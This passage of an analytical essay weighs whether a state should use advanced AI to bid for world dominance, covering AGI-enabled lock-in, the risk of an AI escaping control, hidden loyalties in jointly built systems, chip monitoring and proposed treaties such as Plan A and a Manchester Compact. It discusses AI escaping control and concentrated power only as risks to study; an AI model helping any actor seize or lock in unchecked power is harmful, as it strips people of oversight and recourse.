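A state without foreign rivals can also create new ones by breaking up. No neighbour could match the Mongol Empire in the 1250s, but after the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, his relatives fought over the succession and the empire split into four main parts. The same could happen to a dominant state whose regions, ministries or armed services each ran their own AI and retrained it for their own purposes. Every faction might then have the technology that had defeated the old great powers. The security dilemma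 would return among states with no settled borders or experience of deterring each other.

Distance makes it harder to hold a state together. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun. If a settlement 50 light years away rebelled, the government on Earth would find out 50 years later, and its response would take at least another 50 years to arrive.

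The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. Communities on different worlds would grow apart politically, and eventually biologically, and might have little reason to care what happened to one another. They would also have access to terrible weapons. For example, the technology for pushing an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Deudney therefore thinks people should give up plans for large space colonies.

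A dominant government could forbid space settlement, but it would give up nearly all of the sun's energy and would have to enforce the ban on its own people. It could instead let only loyal machines go, but they would have to stay loyal for as long as the colonies lasted.

### How long such an order could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that this kind of loyalty is technically possible. They think AGI would let an institution pursue the same goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They say it would have to preserve information, carry out its intentions and prevent disruption. They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution or that it would be good.

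Constitutions can last for centuries, but their meaning changes after the people who wrote them die. An AI-based institution could store minds as well as documents. These might be AI systems trained on the founders' values or, if it became possible, detailed simulations of the founders' brains. When an unexpected question arose, the institution could start up a stored mind and ask it.

Digital copies can last almost perfectly because they can correct one another. Suppose each copy of a file independently has a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a particular place before the next check. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance that an error there survives is about three in a trillion. With seven, it is less than one in ten billion trillion.

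To carry out its intentions, the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued its founders' goals. Such systems don't age, and if one's goals began to drift as it learned, the institution could compare it with the stored original and restart it. The institution would then avoid the kind of succession problem that split the Mongol Empire.

Finally, the winner would have to prevent disruption. Finnveden and colleagues examine what has made institutions unstable in the past, including foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. A dominant institution would face no foreign states and would not depend on mortal leaders. It could watch for rebellion and control the introduction of new technology. It could also keep copies of itself in many places so that no natural disaster would destroy them all.

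This argument is weakest at its starting point, because an institution that copies its goals perfectly also copies any mistake in them. Seven identical copies of a badly trained system will all vote the same way. Lock-in therefore cannot protect the winner from loss of control. It requires someone to have solved that problem already, and if the solution only appeared to work, lock-in would make the failure permanent.

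If the founders were tyrants, the danger to everyone else would be that the system might work as intended. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that totalitarian states face a succession dilemma. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, a totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously far behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the regime. Mikhail Gorbachev might be an example. Caplan concluded that the great political danger was movement towards world government, because a single world state would have no freer countries to keep up with or be embarrassed by.

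Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if only one remained. The difference follows partly from the definition, since a world government can hardly exist alongside nearly 200 independent countries. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a very uncertain estimate of below 1% for stable totalitarianism. Both numbers are guesses. Caplan's reasons are more useful, and AI strengthens them, because a ruler who could leave power to an unageing copy of a loyal AI system would not need to persuade an heir.

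Some scholars expect an unjust world order to be unstable. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that Alexander Wendt, a leading theorist of international relations, considers a world government inevitable. Wendt argues that people and states keep struggling until others recognise them as equals, so a world empire would not end the struggle. That may describe the past well, but it depends on people being able to make trouble for those who refuse to recognise them. A government with obedient machines and good surveillance might ignore them indefinitely.

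### Whose security it would be

When a state disarms its rivals and rules them, each person in those countries survives at the winner's discretion, as the countries themselves did before. The winner's own citizens may not be much safer. Governments have often shared power because they needed taxpayers and soldiers, but a government with an automated economy and army would need neither.

John Locke objected to a similar bargain in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he answered people who thought subjects should accept an absolute monarch to be safe from one another. He wrote that this would mean taking care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be "devoured by lions". He also observed that a person is much worse off facing the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than facing 100,000 separate men. The separate men may be dangerous,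 but they don't act together, and some might help.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant applied a similar thought to the whole world. He preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to a single power that had swallowed up the rest. He argued that laws would lose their force as the government's territory grew, resulting in a "soulless despotism" that would finally collapse into anarchy. But a government that used AI to watch every province as closely as its capital would not have to lose control over distant ones, so it might never collapse. The despotism could then last much longer than Kant expected.

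Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not living under anyone's unchecked power, argue that people under a ruler this powerful would be unfree even if the ruler were kind. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) uses the example of a slave with a gentle master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave still has to watch the master's moods and avoid giving offence, and is free to act only as long as the master allows it. On this view, being exposed to such power is itself an injury, even if no harm follows. This closely resembles the distributive half of Kissinger's maxim, applied to people instead of states.

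People under a bad government today can sometimes leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* points out that nobody could escape a world government this way. The possibility of leaving also protects people who stay, because a government that treats them badly may lose its taxpayers and its best scientists. A government whose AI did most of the work would care less about losing them, even if they had somewhere to go.

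### Whether a single authority could protect everyone

Thomas Hobbes, writing before Locke, took the other side. He thought life without a common power was so dangerous that people would do better to accept almost any sovereign. Many people do live safely under governments that could easily crush them. *Singleton*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar case for a single world government. Under one government, the risk of nuclear war would fade, the response to a pandemic would follow a single strategy, and workable rules for AI and synthetic biology would at least be conceivable. The essay's one important exception is a stable tyranny with mass surveillance.

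The exception is large, but a singleton need not be a tyranny. It could be a democratic republic or, as Bostrom imagines, a machine that people hardly notice. Someone who now lives near a border between two hostile nuclear powers might be far safer under such a machine. That would be a real gain, even though the machine could, in theory, have been cruel.

Pettit's objection still applies to a ruler who is merely benevolent, since nobody could do anything if the ruler stopped being so. It has less force against a singleton that other people can check. In a working republic, the courts, the legislature, the army and the public can each make it hard for the others to abuse their power. A singleton could try to reproduce this by giving different institutions their own AI systems, requiring several institutions to agree before anyone retrained the most powerful systems, and letting the public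 remove officials. No part of the government could then ignore the rest, so the singleton would have something like rough parity inside it.

Without government, people are in danger from each other, and under a strong ruler they are in danger from the ruler. Deudney's earlier book, *Bounding Power* (2007), presents republican government as a way to avoid both dangers. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would work for superintelligence, because its power is so great that no limits on it seem credible. If they are right, the best possible outcome is "enlightened despotism". Their doubt seems most justified when one system does everything, and less so when several institutions hold comparable systems, although those institutions might also collude or fight.

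A singleton with effective checks would not make its leaders absolutely secure, because other people could remove them. It might make the population and its constitution very secure, which is a better aim, but a leader who wanted absolute personal security would have no reason to build it.

The timing of the checks would also matter. A state could promise to share power after it dominated the world, but once it had won, nobody could hold it to the promise. Its rivals and its own citizens would face the same commitment problem that makes declining states consider preventive war. They could rely on the checks only if other people could already enforce them before the state won.

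## Weighing the gamble against coexistence and an agreed order

A state with a good chance of winning an AI race still has to decide whether to try. It could bid for dominance, continue to coexist with rivals who can hurt it, or join them in setting up an order that none of them could overturn. These options are hard to compare because their dangers come at different times.

### Step risk and state risk

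In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished step risks, which come from making a transition, from state risks, which come from remaining in some condition. A state risk builds up with time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk arises only when the transition begins and does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. Building superintelligence is perhaps the clearest example.

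A bid for dominance is mostly a step risk. Rivals may start a war to stop it, or the AI may escape control, but a country that gets through the attempt no longer faces those dangers. Living with nuclear-armed rivals is a state risk, in which a small chance of disaster every year eventually adds up to a large one. A government that cares about the distant future might therefore prefer to take one big risk now.

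### When the gamble would pay off

Let f be the chance that the bid causes a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. Let r₁ be the yearly chance of such a catastrophe if rivals go on coexisting, and r₂ the yearly chance after a successful bid. The chance that civilisation survives for T years is then

(1 − r₁)ᵀ with coexistence, and (1 − f)(1 − r₂)ᵀ with a bid.

The bid starts behind because its main risk comes at the beginning. If r₂ is lower than r₁, the bid gives the better chance of survival once

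T > ln(1 − f) / ln((1 − r₁)/(1 − r₂)).

If r₂ is no lower than r₁, the bid never catches up.

Suppose f is 20%, r₁ is 0.5% and r₂ is zero. The bid then breaks even only after about 45 years. If r₁ is 0.1% instead, it takes about 223 years. These risks, like those in the examples that follow, are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the break-even time in years when r₁ is 0.5%.

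| Yearly risk after success (r₂) | Bid fails 10% of the time | Bid fails 20% of the time | Bid fails 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 45 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 26 | 56 | 173 |
| 0.25% | 42 | 89 | 276 |
| 0.4% | 105 | 222 | 690 |
| 0.5% | never | never | never |

We can't infer much about r₁ from history. Nuclear-armed rivals have coexisted since 1949 without a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding one for those 77 years would have been 93% at a yearly risk of 0.1%, 68% at 0.5%, and still 21% at 2%. The record therefore fits both of the values used above, although one makes the break-even time five times as long as the other. A nuclear war also might not destroy civilisation, in which case r₁ would be lower than the risk of war.

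Some of r₁ comes from sources other than rival states. Suppose asteroids and individuals with engineered pathogens account for 0.2 percentage points of the 0.5%, and dominance reduces neither risk. With a 20% chance of failure, the break-even time then rises from 45 years to 74.

The sum counts only survival, so a thousand years of tyranny scores as well as a thousand years of freedom, and a victory that kills 50 million people scores as well as a bloodless one. It also leaves out who bears the losses. A failed bid may kill people in countries that had no say in it, and a successful one will leave them living at the winner's discretion. Even in the country making the bid, many of the adults who took the risk would die before they benefited from it.

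### The value of waiting

That last point would change if superintelligence could greatly extend people's lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He counts only the interests of people alive today and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If it gave them only 20 extra years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

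In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97% figure depends on leaving out future generations, whom Bostrom sets aside for later work. The argument is a reason to build superintelligence at some point, but it gives one state little reason to seize control of it, because a cure for ageing would work just as well if several countries had developed it together.

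It also doesn't show that anyone should hurry, because waiting may make the gamble safer. Ten years of coexistence at a 0.5% annual risk, followed by a gamble with a 10% chance of failure, gives about an 86% chance of survival (0.995¹⁰ × 0.9). Gambling now with a 20% chance of failure gives 80%. With these numbers, it would be worth waiting up to 23 years to halve the gamble's risk.

The best time to stop waiting is when another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of success than the delay would take away. Suppose the risk of failure starts at 20% and falls by a twentieth of its current value every year. The best time is then after about 16 years, with an 84% overall chance of survival. In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually shorter, often less than ten years, because people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. Under many assumptions, he recommends "swift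 to harbor, slow to berth": moving quickly to highly capable AI, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

A state benefits from waiting only if nobody else gambles first. If it holds back for ten years and a rival does not, the world takes the 20% risk anyway, with the rival in charge. A long delay therefore requires either a very long lead or an agreement.

### Whether the danger would stay low

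The philosopher David Thorstad examined a similar bet in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). He shows that humanity being in great danger does not imply that reducing the danger this century would be astronomically valuable. People who think the danger is great often draw that conclusion because reducing it would protect an enormous future.

If every century that humanity survives is worth one unit and the risk of extinction in each century is r, the expected value of the future is (1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, humanity can expect four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If r is 1%, it would raise the expectation from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove now but less future to protect.

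The gain becomes enormous only if we are living in a "time of perils", when risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this, one of which is economic growth. Bostrom cites a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner, written before *Situational Awareness*, which argues that faster growth could end the dangerous period sooner by making societies rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

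A bid for dominance is a bet that victory will end the time of perils. If coexistence carries a yearly risk of 0.5%, civilisation can expect about 200 more years. A bid with a 20% chance of failure changes that to 160 years if the yearly risk afterwards is still 0.5%, 800 if it is 0.1%, and 80,000 if it is 0.001%. A modest fall in risk can justify the gamble over a long enough period, but the very long futures that make it tempting require the risk to become tiny.

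The risk also has to stay tiny. Suppose victory removes all danger for 30 years, after which the winner's empire breaks up and the yearly risk returns to 0.5%. Civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving those 30 years, compared with 86% if nobody had made the bid. After that, the yearly risk is the same either way, so the overall chance of survival remains lower with the bid. The safe period would have to last at least 45 years to make up for the initial gamble. Qin's dynasty lasted only fifteen years after it had defeated all its rivals.

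How much dominance would reduce the risk depends on what makes coexistence dangerous. If the main danger is war between great powers, dominance could remove most of it. If it is cheap pathogens or uncontrollable AI, the winner would still face it, and might get the risk close to zero only with pervasive surveillance and institutions that nobody could change. A tyranny would also be hardest to remove under those conditions, so the survival figures, which don't measure that harm, may leave out the most in the cases where they look best.

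### Agreeing to slow down

States might be able to reduce the yearly risk without conquest. If they built a sufficiently strong common authority, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, but one its members had agreed to. They would still face a step risk while setting it up, because one side might have to expose itself before the other did. The Baruch Plan failed partly for this reason.

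*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit how much computation could be used to train a model. The coalition would verify compliance by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them. It would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. The researchers think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if it were in force today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

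*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would slow AI down instead of stopping it. Kokotajlo is one of its six authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

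The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They find the existing chips, mostly by looking for huge data centres and checking sales records. The project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.
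4. They set a limit on how capable AI systems may be, and raise it for everyone at the same time.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses, and use them, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

The project calculates that a country using only the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Imperfect verification can therefore still provide a useful delay. But the deal can't last indefinitely, because better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on much less hardware. Treaties also lapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

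Around 2040, once both governments are convinced that they can trust their AI systems completely, they would give the systems final control over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy, but no president could start a nuclear war if the AI refused. This would be an agreed singleton, at least with respect to war. It would also make any undetected fault in the systems extremely dangerous, which is why the plan includes years of searching for faults first.

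### Shared benefits and surveillance

Alexander thinks China would accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States has less to gain from a tie. If it agreed, it would do so because it feared losing control and hoped AI would create enough wealth to satisfy everyone. Other countries would get access to the AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

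Sharing AI models would not be enough to preserve the balance of power. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. An agreement on AI safety could therefore hold while one side gained what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. Plan A tries to prevent this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties can monitor.

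Many readers objected that this monitoring would amount to a global panopticon. Alexander rejects the charge in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and seems to be right for now. Tracking the products of a few factories is far less intrusive than giving everyone a wearable camera, as in Bostrom's example of how to stop individuals from destroying cities. But the difference depends on dangerous AI needing a lot of advanced chips. Alexander accepts that once someone could train it on the equipment in a university laboratory, stopping them might require much more authoritarian measures.

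### If the agreement breaks down

An agreement that delays a race could make the race worse if it eventually happens. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A slows software progress but lets the world keep building data centres. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year might therefore take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, or less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

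Suppose the deal has a 5% chance of breaking down each year, which gives it about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If it lasts, the risk in building superintelligence is 5%. If it breaks down, the result is a race with a 20% risk, the same as racing now. Ignoring other dangers, the overall chance of survival is 89%, compared with 80% for an immediate race. But if the extra computing power raises the risk after a breakdown to 40%, the overall chance falls to 81%, barely better than racing now.

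Plan A proposes Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other country kept sending them encrypted permission. This is much like MAIM, except that the rivals would deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

Forethought doubts that either country would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here, the same fear might keep the victim of cheating from punishing the cheat, because the victim's own data centres would be destroyed in return. The punishment would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By then these might make up most of the physical economy. Even a few days of deliberation could be too long,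 and the leaders making the decision might not have signed the deal or share the fears behind it.

Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could wreck both economies before anyone could question it.

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race. Governments could add more later if they needed it, but they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built. The main drawback is that efficient software may reason in ways that people cannot read, while larger, less efficient models can do more of their reasoning in plain language. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall.

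It also raises the concern that Plan A would help China catch up. The United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%, a much smaller gap than today's, and both would have access to the same algorithms. If the deal then failed, China might win the race. This is a real disadvantage for the United States, but it is hard to see how to avoid it completely, because a deal that preserved the whole American lead would leave China with the same reasons to steal, sabotage or attack.

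### Who enforces the rules

Having two countries hold each other's data centres hostage avoids one old objection to world government, that only an overwhelmingly powerful authority could make great powers obey. Each country only has to be able to destroy the other's data centres, not conquer the other country.

The arrangement gets harder with more members. Forethought considers what would happen if Europe caught up. Some European data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, so the United States could not destroy all of them alone. China and Europe might also cheat together. An authority that could defeat any combination of cheats would need more power than all of them together. Whoever controlled it would have the dominance the agreement was supposed to prevent, so the checks inside the authority would matter more than the treaty that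 created it.

Smaller countries may see little difference between an agreed order and an imposed one. Plan A bans a practice everywhere when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this rule merely gives strong countries better information about when to use force. The criticism is partly unfair, since a ban on dangerous training would protect weak countries too. But an order enforced by the United States and China would leave every other country dependent on those two, and the part of Kissinger's maxim about other countries' insecurity would still apply to them.

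### Promises that outlast the balance of power

Inspections can show that a state is keeping its promises today, but not that it will keep them once it is much stronger. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A doesn't address this commitment problem. This is slightly overstated, because the hostage data centres are meant to address it. Friedman is more persuasive about domestic politics. The plan requires the American government to command industry as China's does, and the Chinese government to become as open to auditors as an American institution.

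In *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes settling the terms while rivals can still apply pressure. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month once a panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, declared that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI development, new weapons, space resources, and the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say for reasons of political feasibility.

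The timing is the most useful part of the idea. MacAskill wants the convention to meet before one country has far more power than the others, while the others can still threaten to steal its models, withhold essential equipment or even use nuclear weapons.

A one-month pause would not end a US lead of several months, and it would reduce the danger of theft or attack. MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would soon be worthless because the United States would have all the power anyway. The United States might choose to honour them, but its rivals would be unwise to depend on that, for the reasons Fearon gives. The better reply is that the treaties could require further AI development to take place in an international project, so that the United States never gained sole control.

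The convention could also come at the wrong time. A very fast explosion might be nearly over before the delegates arrived, though MacAskill thinks one lasting months or a few years is more likely. A commenter on the EA Forum warns that governments might instead wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, MacAskill tentatively favours joint development over the other feasible options. Compared with regulated private companies, a joint project could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but it would also concentrate power. MacAskill's version would be easier to set up than one led by the United Nations, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. Membership is crucial because a project that the United States and China both controlled could remove their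 reason to race, whereas one that excluded China might look to Beijing like a larger group's bid for dominance.

AI might also make promises easier to keep. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments. Two countries might, for example, build and inspect an AI system together, give it control over the chips they both needed, and make sure neither could change its instructions alone. A rising state could then make promises it could not break later, which would give a declining state less reason to start a preventive war.

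Each country would need to be sure that the system had no hidden loyalty to the other. People can't yet verify this for today's AI, and the country with better AI would presumably be better at hiding a flaw. The system would also need enough power to resist whichever country later wanted to break the agreement. Both problems are easier to solve while the two sides are fairly equal, so a leader that waits until it has won before offering binding terms may find that nobody can check them.

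### The Manchester Compact

The proposal closest to ordinary diplomacy asks for much less. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek this "Manchester Compact" when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

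- People can make AI do what they want, tell when it is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement does not propose limiting computing power, counting chips or punishing governments that break the rules. It therefore does little about rivalry between states, and a country could satisfy all four aims while trying to outgrow or disarm other countries. But governments cannot enforce a limit on dangerous AI until they agree on how to recognise dangerous AI. The UK AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards for discussion and is offering to help other countries test advanced models. If American and Chinese experts used the same tests, they would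 have some of the groundwork for a stricter treaty.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) thinks Britain can lead this effort but needs the United States and China to take part. Without them, the compact would mostly bind countries in no position to seek dominance. Both have some reason to join, since neither would have to give up chips or reveal how far its most advanced projects had got.
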